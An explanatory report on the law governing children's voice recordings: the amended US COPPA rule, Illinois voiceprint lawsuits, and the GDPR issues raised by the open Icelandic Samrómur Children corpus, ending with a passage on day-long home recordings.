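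Industry groups objected that the FTC lacked the authority to add biometric identifiers to the rule. Congress had allowed it to add only identifiers that allow contact with a specific person, physically or online, and the groups argued that biometric data do not. The FTC replied that people already use their faces and fingerprints to unlock phones and log in to accounts, and that companies can use such data to find and contact someone. It also expected that companies could combine biometric identifiers with consumer profiles to target advertisements at particular children.

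Companies also disliked that the rule covers any biometric identifier that "can be used" to recognise a person automatically. Several commenters asked the FTC to change this to "is used", which would have let a company store children's voiceprints without asking parents as long as it had not yet recognised anyone with them. The FTC refused because the change would have encouraged companies to stockpile sensitive data for later, and because the agency would have had trouble proving what companies did with the data.

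The FTC did give way on another part of its 2024 proposal, which would also have covered "data derived from voice data, gait data, or facial data". Many commenters called this vague or too broad. For example, the average pitch of a girl's voice and the fact that she speaks slowly are both derived from voice data, but neither identifies her. Commenters warned that the wording would hamper connected toys, educational software and speech-enabled apps for children with disabilities. Some added that it contradicted the FTC's own plan to exempt certain short-lived recordings from parental consent. The FTC accepted that the phrase might include data that cannot currently identify anyone, and removed the phrase. It had mainly wanted to cover the numerical templates that software makes from a voice or a face, so it named voiceprints and facial templates in the rule instead.

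Speech recognition software commonly converts audio into lists of numbers before it does anything else. The rule covers those numbers if they can be used to recognise the child, even if the engineers only wanted to know what the child said. Numbers that cannot identify a child today may do so when the technology improves, and a company that kept them would then hold personal information it had never asked a parent about.

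Another reason derived data and transcripts can count as personal information is that the rule covers anything about a child that a company collects from the child online and combines with an identifier. A transcript of a child's question about the size of dinosaurs is harmless by itself, but Amazon stored such transcripts with codes that linked them to a named child.

### Consent from a parent

Before it collects a child's personal information, a company must tell a parent what it wants to collect and why, and then obtain verifiable parental consent. This means taking reasonable steps, given the available technology, to make sure that the person who agrees really is the parent. The rule lists these methods:

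- The parent signs a form and returns it by post, fax or scan.
- The parent uses a credit card, debit card or online payment system that notifies the account holder of each transaction.
- The parent calls a toll-free number or joins a video call with trained staff.
- The company checks the parent's government identification against a database.
- The company compares the parent's photo identification with a picture of her face, and a trained person confirms the match.
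- The parent answers multiple-choice questions that a 12-year-old in the household could not reasonably answer.
- The parent replies to an e-mail or text message, and the company then confirms the reply by a further message, a letter or a phone call.

The company may use e-mail or text messages to get a parent's consent only if it does not disclose the child's information to others, because a child could easily answer in the parent's name. For the same reason, the FTC rejected a proposal to accept a single reply with no confirmation.

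Some commenters pointed out that matching a parent's face with her passport or driving licence creates its own privacy risks. The FTC answered that companies do not have to offer this method and must promptly delete both images if they do. The payment method used to require a charge. One organisation that certifies companies under COPPA called dropping this requirement "a step backwards", because a parent might never notice a transaction without a charge and more children now have debit cards. The FTC replied that the organisation had cited no evidence that children under 13 have debit cards, and that more parents would use the method if it cost them nothing.

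COPPA requires a company to check who is giving consent, whereas a school study usually accepts a signed form without checking who signed it. But unlike the research rules, COPPA does not require the child's assent, so a company can comply while recording a child who would rather not talk.

### Separate consent for AI training by other companies

Since the amendments, a company that wants to disclose a child's information to a third party must get separate consent from a parent, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The rule does not define "integral", but the FTC says in its notice that the term covers whatever is necessary to provide the product the customer asked for. Disclosing children's data for payment, for advertising or "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" is not integral.

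Suppose a small company makes a storytelling app and pays a larger one to turn children's speech into text. The app cannot work without transcription, so the parent's general consent is enough, although the notice to parents must mention it. If the larger company also wants to keep the audio to train its own models, the app maker needs the parent's separate consent first. If the parent refuses, the child can still use the app, because the FTC does not let companies make access depend on consent to such disclosures.

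Some commenters called the second consent redundant and predicted "consent fatigue", in which parents who face too many requests stop reading them. The FTC responded by letting companies choose when to ask. They may include the question in the first consent form or wait until the child reaches a feature that needs it, as long as the parent agrees to the disclosure by a distinct action and is not tricked into it. A single question about AI training is probably easier to understand than the same information in the middle of a privacy policy, though fatigue is a reasonable worry.

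One commenter also warned that the requirement would hinder independent research. It may well, because the rule has no exception for research. A speech company that wants to give a university identifiable recordings of young children normally has to get the parents' separate consent.

The separate consent does not apply when a company trains its own models on recordings it collected itself, though the company must still tell parents about this purpose and obtain their general consent. This favours a company like Amazon, which builds its own speech software, over a small developer that buys it from someone else. Section 312.7 offers some protection by forbidding companies to make a child hand over more information than an activity reasonably requires. The FTC reads this as a ban that applies even if a parent consents. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, wanted the FTC to say that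 companies should strip identifying details from most or all children's data before using them for machine learning, but the FTC left the section unchanged.

### The audio exception

A strict consent requirement would cause problems for voice search by children who cannot yet type. A five-year-old might ask a tablet what penguins eat, and the tablet has to record her voice to answer. Companies asked the FTC whether they needed a parent's consent if they deleted the recording almost at once. In its *Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding the Applicability of the COPPA Rule* (2017), the FTC answered that a company collects a recording as soon as it gathers the audio, however briefly it keeps it. But the FTC said it would not take action against a company that used the recording only in place of typed words and then deleted it, since there was little risk that anyone would use such a file to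 contact the child.

The 2025 amendments turned this promise into a formal exception, in section 312.5(c)(9). A company needs no parental consent for a recording if it meets four conditions:

| Condition | Answering a question about penguins | Keeping the recording for research |
|---|---|---|
| The company collects the audio and no other personal information | Meets it, if the device does not ask for her name or other details | Usually fails, because researchers want to know at least who is speaking or which recordings belong together |
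| It uses the audio only to respond to the child's specific request | Meets it | Fails, because analysing speech or training a model is another purpose |
| It does not disclose the audio | Meets it, if nobody else receives the file for their own use | Fails if the company shares the file with outside researchers |
| It deletes the audio immediately after responding | Meets it | Fails, because nobody can study a recording that no longer exists |

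A company has to meet all four conditions, so a recording kept for research cannot qualify. Careful design could solve the problems with identifiers and sharing, but research is by definition a use beyond answering the child, and it nearly always requires keeping the audio for a while. Even training a model on the audio in the seconds before deletion would break the rule. The 2017 policy also ruled out using the audio in those seconds to identify the speaker by voice.

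The company must still state in its online privacy notice what it uses the recordings for and that it deletes them immediately. Parents cannot easily check this. When the FTC considered a broader exception for biometric data that companies promptly delete, one commenter pointed out that deletion is hard to verify, and state attorneys general noted that even briefly stored data can be stolen or misused. The FTC rejected the broader exception, as well as a proposal to treat children's photographs and fingerprints like short-lived audio.

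### How long a company may keep a recording

The older rule required companies to keep children's data no longer than reasonably necessary, and this requirement was the basis of the Alexa case. But it set no time limits, and some commenters feared that companies would read it as allowing them to keep data forever. The amended section 312.10 forbids indefinite retention. It also requires a company to have a written policy stating why it collects children's information, what business need it has for keeping it and when it will delete it. The company must publish this policy in its online notice so that parents can read it before they agree.

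Many companies asked for exceptions so that they could keep some data indefinitely to prevent fraud, meet other legal duties or preserve a child's game scores. One group mentioned products for which parents had bought lifetime subscriptions. The FTC replied that a company can set a reasonable period for any of these purposes, such as a certain time after the child last used the service, but the period has to end. Others asked the FTC to confirm that a parent could tell a company to keep the data, but it saw no need to change the text. Amazon's settlement, by contrast, let parents keep an inactive profile that Amazon would otherwise have had to delete. Trade groups also complained about the work of writing a policy, which the FTC estimated would take about ten hours.

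The retention limit is weaker than it looks. The FTC first proposed barring companies from keeping data for any "secondary purpose". When companies asked whether this included improving their products, the FTC explained that it meant any purpose missing from the company's notice, then removed the phrase as unnecessary. A company can therefore list "improving our speech recognition" as a purpose from the start. Because speech recognition can always get better, the limit depends in practice on the deadline the company sets for itself. The rule sets no maximum number of years, and the FTC has not yet said how long would be too long to keep a voice recording.

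The rule does not mention trained models. It defines deletion as removing personal information so that nobody can retrieve it in the normal course of business. A company that trains a model with parents' consent and deletes the audio on time can probably keep the model.

With a parent's broad consent, a university archive may keep a child's recording indefinitely, but COPPA forbids a company to do so even if the parent doesn't object. There is some sense in this, because a company's circumstances can change in ways parents don't foresee. In November 2026, 42 attorneys general challenged a plan by Character.AI, a chatbot company, to auction its platform together with its users' private chats. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the sale would include the histories of more than 21 million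 US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The company had told users it would not sell their personal information, and the buyer would not have to honour their deletion requests. Many of the minors are probably too old for COPPA to cover, but the only sure way to keep a child's conversations out of such a sale is to delete them beforehand.

### COPPA and the 60-child study

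In the school study with 60 seven-year-olds, COPPA would probably not bind the university, but it would bind the company that runs the chatbot once the research team had told it the children's ages. The company could not use the audio exception, which requires immediate deletion of the audio, because the sample form gives it 30 days to delete the children's voices and words. It would therefore need verifiable consent from the parents. A signed paper form is an accepted method, so the university's consent form could serve both purposes if it also contained the company's notice. The university and the company would have to agree on how to prove that parents had consented, preferably without giving the company 60 names it does not need. The company promises not to train on the children's words, so nobody has to ask for separate consent to training. COPPA would not limit how long the university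 keeps its own recordings and transcripts, or cover drawings the children make on paper and give to the researchers.

### From the thirteenth birthday

COPPA covers only children under 13. If the university repeated its study with 14-year-olds, the ethics board would still expect permission from their parents and assent from the teenagers. COPPA would require neither from the chatbot company, even if it made voiceprints of the teenagers. Brandenburg and Vandris (2026) note in *What Recent FTC Enforcement Actions Reveal About COPPA Risks* that Congress was considering a bill in February 2026, nicknamed COPPA 2.0, that would extend some of the protections to teenagers.

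Younger children can lose their protection by giving a false age. A service that appeals to children but doesn't mainly target them may ask visitors their age and apply COPPA only to those who say they are under 13. It has to ask neutrally, without suggesting an age or encouraging anyone to lie. Some commenters wanted companies to check the answers, but the FTC said it did not have enough evidence about the costs and benefits to require this. A ten-year-old who enters an earlier birth year may therefore be able to talk to such a service without her parents hearing about it.

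### Enforcement since April 2026

The FTC signalled that it would enforce the amended rule. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, told a Senate committee that COPPA remained one of the agency's main priorities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Face New Enforcement Risks Under Kids’ Privacy Update*. But no COPPA action announced between the April deadline and early December 2026 appears to concern voice recordings. Recent cases on the FTC's list were about children's videos on YouTube, location data from a toy company's app and an anonymous messaging service.

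In August the Justice Department (2026) announced the largest COPPA settlement of this period, under which TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, would pay $400 million. That case did not concern voices either. A month later a federal judge refused to approve a settlement that would have cancelled an earlier order against TikTok, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reports. Nobody has yet tested in court the amended rule's provisions on voiceprints and retention, or the FTC's view that AI training is not integral to a service. That view appears only in the explanatory notice, not in the rule itself, so a company could challenge it in court.

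Companies that make AI models now also face legal claims over children's data. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes a proposed class action that private plaintiffs filed in October over OpenAI's collection of children's data. A day later, eight state attorneys general announced their own suits against the company, on a wider range of accusations.

### Voiceprint lawsuits in Illinois

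Most of the 2026 lawsuits about voices are based on state law, especially the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which requires companies to get consent before they collect a person's voiceprint. The act protects adults as well as children, so its protections don't change when a child turns 13, and people can sue under it themselves instead of waiting for a regulator.

Amazon is also being sued over Alexa's Voice ID feature, which recognises people by their voices. Levine (2025), in *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit*, reports that a federal judge has certified a class of Illinois residents for whom Amazon created a Voice ID voiceprint on or after June 27, 2014. The two sides had not settled by early October 2026 and had scheduled mediation for the end of that month.

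Other cases depend on whether a company that holds a recording also holds a voiceprint. In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit accusing Meta of collecting voiceprints from Messenger users, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Meta In 'Voiceprint' Battle* (2026). Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* adds that the parties still dispute whether Meta obtained the plaintiff's recordings in a way that could identify her. The FTC faced a similar question when it chose "can be used" over "is used". If courts settle on a similarly broad reading, companies that store ordinary recordings will find it harder to argue that they hold no biometric data.

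Consent can decide such a case before the court reaches the technical questions. Kimery (2026), in *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*, reports that Meta won a separate suit under California law in September because the judge found that the plaintiff had authorised the use of his voice data. In Illinois, by contrast, people who telephoned Walmart say in a proposed class action that nobody asked for their consent, according to Kimery's *Walmart sued over alleged voiceprint collection from customer calls* (2026). In August, plaintiffs accused nine technology companies of training AI on voice recordings without consent, according to The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026).

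A suit against Zoom is closer to researchers' daily work, since many teams interview families by video and the University of Wisconsin–Madison lets its researchers use Zoom for AI transcription. Richards (2026), in *Zoom class action claims AI Companion collects voiceprints without consent*, reports that the suit alleges Zoom's AI assistant collects and shares the voiceprints of meeting participants in Illinois. The court has not ruled, but before a team turns on automatic transcription for a call with a child in Illinois, it should find out whether the software makes voiceprints to tell speakers apart and whether the form the child's parents signed mentions them.

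## An open Icelandic corpus of children's voices and European data protection law

Samrómur Children contains 131 hours of Icelandic children reading aloud, and anyone can download it for free. The Language and Voice Lab at Reykjavik University gathered the recordings through a public website and released them in 2021. Unlike COPPA, the GDPR covers the university, and it gives the children rights over their recordings that last into adulthood. These include the right to have data erased, which is hard to exercise when thousands of strangers may hold copies.

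### How the lab collected the recordings

Iceland has about 400,000 people, so technology companies have little commercial reason to make their products understand Icelandic. The state therefore paid for a language technology programme. Its plan, *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2019-2023* (2020), included speech recognition for children and teenagers. From October 2019, visitors to the Samrómur website used a phone or computer to record themselves reading sentences from the screen. Children aged ten and under got sentences of two to eight words, and the team removed prompts with unsuitable language (Mena, Mollberg and colleagues, *Samrómur Children*, 2022).

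Recording children as they read scripted sentences protects their privacy better than recording their conversations. A girl who reads a line from an encyclopedia reveals how she speaks, but in conversation she might also mention that her brother is in hospital.

Hedström, Mollberg and colleagues (2022) report in *Samrómur* that anyone who gave an age under 18 had to enter a national ID number and a parent's or guardian's e-mail address. The adult then confirmed consent by clicking a link in an e-mail. Schools could also send the lab a list of pupils' ID numbers and parents' addresses so that the system could e-mail all the parents at once. The click shows only that someone with access to the mailbox agreed. A 12-year-old could have entered a second address of her own, though addresses supplied by a school are harder to fake.

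Three competitions, two for primary schools and one for workplaces, produced 84% of the 1.5 million recordings that adults and children made for Samrómur. The second school competition, in January 2021, brought in 790,000 recordings in a week. Iceland's president promoted the contests on television, and the best schools in each size group could win a prize. Some pupils misread sentences on purpose to raise their school's score faster.

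### What the lab published, and for whom

The children's corpus contains 137,597 recordings from 3,175 speakers aged 4 to 17. The recordings are single sentences that last 3.4 seconds on average. The audio comes with a file of speaker details, whose 19 columns include age, gender, dialect and native language. The corpus includes no names. According to its documentation, *Samrómur Children Icelandic Speech 1.0* (Mena, Borsky and colleagues, 2021), the only identifier is a session number, which also serves as the speaker's number.

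Iceland's national repository for language data lists the corpus as publicly available under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY 4.0 (Mena, Borsky and colleagues, 2021). The licence lets anyone copy, change and republish the recordings for any purpose, including commercial ones, if they credit the source. The download page for *Samrómur Children 21.09* (Mena, Borsky and colleagues, 2021) on OpenSLR, a site for speech data, offers the same files from servers in the EU and China.

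An American archive, the Linguistic Data Consortium, distributes the same recordings on stricter terms. Its *For-Profit Member User License Agreement for Samrómur Children Icelandic Speech 1.0* limits companies to linguistic education, research and technology development, and bars them from redistributing the data or giving third parties access to the originals. These terms do little to protect the children, because a company can avoid them by downloading the open version.

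A Creative Commons licence covers copyright and similar rights. It does not license anyone's privacy rights, so a downloader in Europe who handles personal data must still comply with the GDPR.

### Whether the recordings are personal data

Even without names, these recordings are unlikely to be anonymous, because Iceland has only about 65,000 children aged 4 to 17 and roughly one in twenty of them is in the corpus. If a ten-year-old girl in Akureyri read 50 sentences, about three minutes of speech, during the January 2021 competition, people who know her could recognise her voice. The speaker details make identification easier, especially for a child whose native language is rare in Iceland.

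The official Icelandic guide *Audio recordings and data protection* (Ísland.is) states that a recording involves personal data if the people on it can be identified, for example because they give their names. Prompts written by someone else will seldom identify the child reading them, but the child's voice still might. The University of Eastern Finland's *Privacy Notice For Scientific Research Automatic Speech Recognition for Assessing Childrens Speech* (2023) takes the cautious view and classes the audio in a similar Finnish collection as personal data, even though the university received no names or contact details.

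Someone abroad who knows no Icelanders may have no realistic way of identifying the girl. That person could cite the Court of Justice's ruling in EDPS v SRB to argue that the files are not personal data for them. The lab cannot easily make the same argument, because it published the recordings to everyone, including the girl's neighbours.

### When a voice becomes biometric data

The GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm their unique identification. A voiceprint made from a recording generally meets this definition, but an ordinary recording does not, however distinctive the voice.

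Article 9 prohibits the use of biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person" unless an exception applies. The purpose matters more here than in the American rule, which covers any voiceprint that can be used to recognise a child. Training a speech recogniser on Samrómur Children to identify the words a child said is probably not covered by this part of Article 9, but building software to tell whether two recordings come from the same child is much more likely to be covered.

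The corpus documentation and the LDC catalogue entry by Hernández Mena, Borsky and colleagues (2022) both recommend the corpus for speaker verification and speaker identification as well as speech recognition. Researchers have since run recognition tests on these voices. They could argue that matching one session number to another identifies nobody, because no name is attached. But it would be safer to assume that Article 9 applies and rely on one of its exceptions, such as explicit consent or research under a national or EU law with suitable safeguards.

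Article 9 also protects data that reveal ethnic origin or concern health. A child's native language may suggest their ethnic origin, and a stammer may reveal information about their health. The lab therefore could not assume that Article 9 didn't apply just because it made no voiceprints.

### Agreeing to take part, and the legal basis for using data

An ethics board looks for permission and assent, but each organisation also needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR for everything it does with personal data, including storing it. Article 6 lists six legal bases, one of which is consent. Three of the six are plausible for a speech corpus, and the choice affects what happens if a child changes her mind.

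| Legal basis | Who might use it | If the girl changes her mind |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | A lab that asks families directly | She can withdraw at any time. The lab must stop using the recordings and normally has to delete them |
| A task in the public interest | A university whose legal tasks include research | She can object, but the university may continue if the research is necessary for that task |
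| Legitimate interests | A company or other private body | She can object, and the organisation generally has to show compelling reasons to continue |

Mena and colleagues present the guardian's agreement as a GDPR requirement, so the lab appears to have used consent as its legal basis too. A team that reuses a corpus can have a different legal basis from the team that collected it. *Privacy notice donate speech corpus*, from the Munich language technology group MaiNLP, covers the reuse of a Finnish collection of donated speech. The group's legal basis is public-interest research at a public university, and it does not ask the speakers for consent again. A company that downloaded the Icelandic corpus would more likely claim legitimate interests. It would have to weigh these against the speakers' interests, and Article 6 gives particular weight to the interests of children.

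Consent under the GDPR has to be freely given, specific and informed, and an ethics form may not meet that standard. *Leiðbeiningar um samþykki* (2018), guidance from Iceland's data protection authority, Persónuvernd, explains that consent is not free if a person is under great pressure or would suffer for refusing. A school competition puts some pressure on families, because the class loses points when a parent ignores the e-mail, and the other children may know it. This is probably not great pressure, but a lab that wants to be sure could score schools in a way that does not depend on how many parents agree.

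The schools needed their own legal basis before sending out pupils' ID numbers and parents' addresses. The Icelandic Data Protection Authority's *Permission to process personal data from a parent or child* tells schools and other public bodies that they generally cannot rely on consent, and that the processing must be necessary and have a basis in law. Helping a university with a speech competition isn't obviously necessary for running a school. The simplest solution is for the school to forward the lab's invitation and let parents enter their own details.

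In a notice to schools about photographs of pupils, Persónuvernd said that parents must be told the purpose and the recipients before they consent. Anyone in the world can obtain an open corpus and use it for whatever purpose they choose. A consent form could honestly read: "Anyone will be able to download your child's voice and use it to build products, including ones that imitate voices. We will not know who they are." Some parents would still agree, to help Icelandic survive, but they would be consenting to much more than their child's participation in a reading contest.

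### Age limits for consent online

The GDPR has no general rule that everyone under 18 needs a guardian's consent, although Mena and colleagues write that it does. Article 8 covers online services that are offered directly to children and rely on consent. It sets the age at which children can consent for themselves at 16 and lets each country lower it to as little as 13. Germany kept 16, France chose 15 and Iceland chose 13. Below the national limit, a parent must give or authorise the consent, and the service must make reasonable efforts to check this.

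It is doubtful whether Article 8 of the GDPR covers Samrómur. The article applies to services normally provided for payment, including many free websites that earn money from advertising. A university site that collects donated speech may not qualify. If it doesn't, Icelandic rules on children's capacity apply, and the data protection authority says that a child's consent always depends on the child's age and development.

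The lab's limit of 18 was therefore probably stricter than data protection law required for a 15-year-old, but it was sensible. Article 8 was written for everyday decisions such as opening an account, which a teenager can later close. Publishing a voice recording under an irrevocable licence is a bigger step. A good consent form would also ask for the teenager's own agreement.

### Reuse, storage and impact assessments

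Article 5 of the GDPR presumes that scientific research is compatible with the purpose for which the data were collected. It also lets researchers keep identifiable data longer than other users may. Both concessions depend on the safeguards in Article 89, which require researchers to keep data to a minimum, replace names with codes where they can, and stop using identifiable data if the research does not need them.

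Open release fits badly with these conditions. Article 5 allows longer storage only while the organisation uses the data solely for research, archiving in the public interest or statistics. The lab can keep to this itself, but the Creative Commons licence places no similar limit on a company that downloads the files. The lab also needs a reason for publishing the speaker details. Age and gender are easy to justify, because the team used them to build a balanced test set. It is harder to justify giving every downloader each child's dialect and native language as well. The lab could have shared those two columns only with researchers who asked for them.

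Article 35 requires an impact assessment before an organisation starts processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The organisation describes the planned processing, considers whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and how it will reduce them. If a high risk remains, the organisation must consult the regulator before it begins. European guidelines list nine criteria for high risk and suggest that meeting two is usually enough to require an assessment. Samrómur Children meets at least two, since children count as vulnerable and the collection is large. The papers on the corpus do not mention an assessment. One would have been most useful before publication, when the lab could still choose between an open download and an application form.

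### Removing a recording after open release

The girl from Akureyri turns 18 in 2028. If she then finds recordings of herself at age ten in the corpus, she can ask for them to be deleted, as she could have done before turning 18. The Icelandic authority says that children can always change their minds, and gives the example of a child who wants her photographs removed from a school website. The GDPR's preamble adds that the right to erasure is particularly relevant to someone who consented as a child without fully understanding the risks, and that the person can still use it as an adult.

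She writes to the lab, which normally has a month to respond. The lab can look her up if it kept a list linking ID numbers to session numbers, but if it destroyed the list to protect the children, it may truthfully answer that it doesn't know which speaker she is. Article 11 does not oblige organisations to keep identifying data just to answer requests, but she may supply more information herself. She might remember when she took part and which sentences she read, or send a new recording for comparison. Her voice will have changed, though, and comparing the recordings would itself involve a voiceprint. She may also have more than one speaker number, because Hedström and colleagues note that the system counted people twice if they changed devices without logging in.

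Once the lab has found the files, she has a strong case for having them deleted. She can withdraw the consent under which the lab held them, and Article 17 then requires deletion unless the lab has another legal basis or an exception applies. The research exception is unlikely to apply, because losing her 50 recordings, about 0.04% of the corpus, would hardly impair the research. Even the most prolific speaker Mena and colleagues mention, with 1,000 recordings, accounts for less than 1% of the corpus.

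The lab could reply that other researchers need the corpus unchanged to reproduce published results. This argument is stronger for the test set, which has only five minutes of speech for each combination of age and gender, than for the 127 hours of training data. But the lab can publish a new version without her recordings and note what changed. The exception also does not clearly give the lab a new legal basis for keeping the recordings after she has withdrawn her consent.

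Deleting the lab's own copy leaves many others. Where an organisation has made data public and must erase them, Article 17 requires it to take reasonable steps to tell others who are using the data that she wants copies and links removed. What is reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost. For this corpus the lab would have to deal with several places:

| Where copies are | What the lab can do |
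|---|---|
| The Icelandic repository | Replace the files and put a notice on the page, but not recall earlier downloads |
| OpenSLR and its mirrors | Ask the operators to replace the files on every server |
| The LDC | Ask it to replace the files and write to the organisations that signed its agreement |
| Copies that other people have posted | Search for them and ask whoever posted or hosts them to take them down |

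The situation in the last row has already occurred. On Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and datasets, a user has posted a version of the corpus as *samromur_children_test* (Ericwang) under the same open licence. The lab can find that version with a search, but not a copy on an engineer's hard drive in a country where the GDPR does not apply. It would also have to check its other releases, since a set of spoken queries from the Language and Voice Lab (2021) includes speakers as young as six.

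She can probably get the recordings removed from the official versions so that future downloaders will not receive them, but she cannot get them back from everyone who already has them. Downloaders for whom her voice is personal data have their own duties under the GDPR, and she could write to them, but neither she nor the lab knows who most of them are. Models already trained on her voice are a further problem.

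A lab can make withdrawal easier before it publishes anything. It could give every family a random withdrawal code, so that a speaker can find her own files later without the lab keeping a list of names. It could also release numbered versions on a fixed schedule, leaving out withdrawn files each time, and ask downloaders to register an e-mail address so that it can notify them. Removals still wouldn't reach every copy, but they would reach far more than they do now.

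### Open release and controlled access

The case for open release is strong in a small language. Mena and colleagues call Samrómur Children the first corpus devoted to Icelandic children's speech, so before 2021 anyone who wanted to build a reading app for Icelandic pupils had to record children first. The state programme chose open licences to encourage such commercial products. Without these products, Icelandic children may end up speaking English to their devices, a problem that protecting their recordings would not solve.

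Openness also lets others check results. Mena and colleagues trained a recogniser on the children's recordings and reported a word error rate of 24.47% on the test set. A similar system trained on a similar amount of adult speech from Samrómur had an error rate of 12.98%. Because they published the audio with a fixed test set, students anywhere can rerun the experiment or try to improve on the result. The result also shows that recognition of Icelandic children's speech needs more work, which is an argument for sharing the data as widely as possible.

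Under controlled access, users must apply, identify themselves and accept conditions before they receive the data. The keeper then knows whom to contact when a child withdraws, and can forbid users to identify speakers or clone voices. The conditions have to be chosen with the children in mind. The LDC agreement, for example, restricts copying but does not itself ban attempts to identify a speaker or require companies to delete a child's files on request.

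*Talrómur 4 (26.04)* (Nikulásdóttir and Schnell, 2026), a newer Icelandic corpus, has controlled access. It contains recordings of three ten-year-olds, made for software that speaks in a child's voice. The state funded this corpus too, but developers have to contact the project and accept a restrictive licence from the University of Iceland. The caution makes sense, because such software needs long, clean recordings of each child and can end up sounding like that child. With only three speakers, people who know the children could also easily recognise them.

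Another approach is to withhold the audio. The Bridge2AI-Voice project collected 59.5 hours of speech from 656 people aged 2 to 17 at a children's hospital, for research on the voice as a sign of illness. Approved users receive spectrograms (pictures of the frequencies in a sound over time) and other measurements, but not the recordings. The project considers these data low risk. However, software can often turn a detailed spectrogram back into rough speech, so keeping the access controls is wise.

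Requiring registration for the Icelandic corpus would have added little burden. A student in another country could still have had the files the same day, and the lab would have known whom to contact if a participant withdrew. Registration would mainly have disadvantaged people who wanted to republish the data, and republishing is what makes removal so difficult. An open licence is easier to defend for recordings of adults, who can decide for themselves, and the lab had already released 114 hours of adult speech.

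### Changes under negotiation in the EU

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would have made explicit that information is not personal data for an organisation that has no realistic means of identifying the person, even if another organisation could. A speech company in Lisbon with no connections in Iceland could then have argued more confidently that the GDPR did not cover its use of Samrómur Children, and that it could ignore the girl's request. A Council of the EU document records that the EU's data protection bodies adopted a joint opinion on the package in February 2026. They urged lawmakers not to change the definition of personal data.

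The member states agreed. Their negotiating position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), leaves the definition unchanged, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

The other change that matters for speech corpora is a definition of scientific research, which the GDPR's articles have never had. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, quotes the Commission's version, which includes technological development that supports innovation if the work aims to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing and follows ethical standards. It also lets researchers pursue a commercial interest. A company that trained an Icelandic speech recogniser on children's voices might therefore qualify for the research rules on reuse, storage and erasure. It would still have to show that it was adding to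 general knowledge, which would be difficult if it published nothing.

In the European Parliament, the two members leading the work disagree about how to define research. Aura Salla proposed a definition based on the OECD's account of research and development, whereas Marina Kaljurand wants to limit the term to independent work in the public interest. Other members have tabled amendments, some to include the training and testing of AI systems and some to exclude them. Wyber, writing for a group that represents libraries and researchers, prefers a clear definition to case-by-case court decisions. A clear definition would help a speech lab plan, but a wide one would give a child less power to have her recordings deleted from a company's collection.

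The Council of the EU has shifted its position on the same question. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights group EDRi welcomed an early compromise that dropped the new definition. Under another 2026 Council draft, research would be judged partly by whether it is methodical and systematic, and work by companies could also qualify. In its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, Science Europe, an association of research organisations, also argues that method should matter more than the expected contribution to innovation.

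None of this is law yet. *Ranking* (2026), by the privacy campaign group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 amendments in the Parliament. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that divisions in the largest party group led members to pause their talks. Negotiations between the institutions had not yet begun when Science Europe published its statement on November 27, 2026. Even after the EU adopts a text, Iceland will apply it only once it is added to the agreement linking Iceland to the EU's single market.

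The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on research, also from 2026, interpret current law and could need revision if the definition changes.

### The UK after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

The United Kingdom has already amended its version of the GDPR through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and most of the Act's data protection changes took effect in February 2026. The Act defines scientific research as any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether publicly or privately funded and whether or not it is commercial. A British company developing speech recognition for children could therefore count as a researcher more easily than under Kaljurand's proposal.

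The Act also lets people consent to an area of scientific research when researchers cannot yet specify every purpose. The request must follow recognised ethical standards, and people must be able to consent to only part of the research where its purposes allow. A British version of Samrómur could ask parents to consent to "research on speech recognition for children", with a separate choice about speaker identification. This consent could hardly cover every use that CC BY 4.0 permits, because many of those uses are not research.

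The Act adds a duty for online services that children are likely to use. Their design must take account of how best to protect and support children, and of children's different needs at different ages. This duty could apply to the website or app that records a child, if it legally counts as an online service, but not to a corpus that engineers download afterwards. The UK's minimum age for consent to online services remains 13.

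The Act kept the right to erasure and its research exception. A British 18-year-old could ask a university to delete her recordings on much the same grounds as the girl from Akureyri, and would have the same trouble getting copies deleted.

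## Day-long recordings in the home

A recorder that a toddler wears from breakfast to bedtime picks up whatever people say nearby, including his parents' phone calls and his grandmother's comments about the neighbours. The children in the Icelandic corpus, by contrast, read out sentences chosen for them. Researchers have made many thousands of day-long recordings since the late 2000s to study how much speech young children hear and how they learn to talk.

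*HomeBank* (VanDam, Warlaumont and MacWhinney, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The researchers give the family a small recorder and clothes designed to hold it. A parent switches the recorder on when the child wakes up and off at the end of the day, and the researchers then copy the file. Most recordings last from a few hours to 16 hours.

Many teams use a recorder and software from the LENA Foundation, an American organisation. The software divides the day into short segments and labels each one as, for example, the child wearing the recorder, another child, a woman, a man, a television or silence. In one collection of 785 recordings, it produced an average of 29,047 segments per recording. It also estimates how many words adults spoke, how often the child made a sound and how often the child and an adult took turns. It does not work out what anybody said. Around 70% of the audio contains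 no speech, according to Li, Lavechin and colleagues (2025) in *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood*.

### Why consent is harder than in a laboratory

A parent who consents to a day-long recording at home can't know what her family will say during it, whereas before a laboratory task she can look at the toys and read the questions. *Longform recordings of everyday life* (Cychosz, Romeo and colleagues, 2020) is still the main guide to this problem. Its ten authors had taken more than 15 studies of this kind through ethics review.

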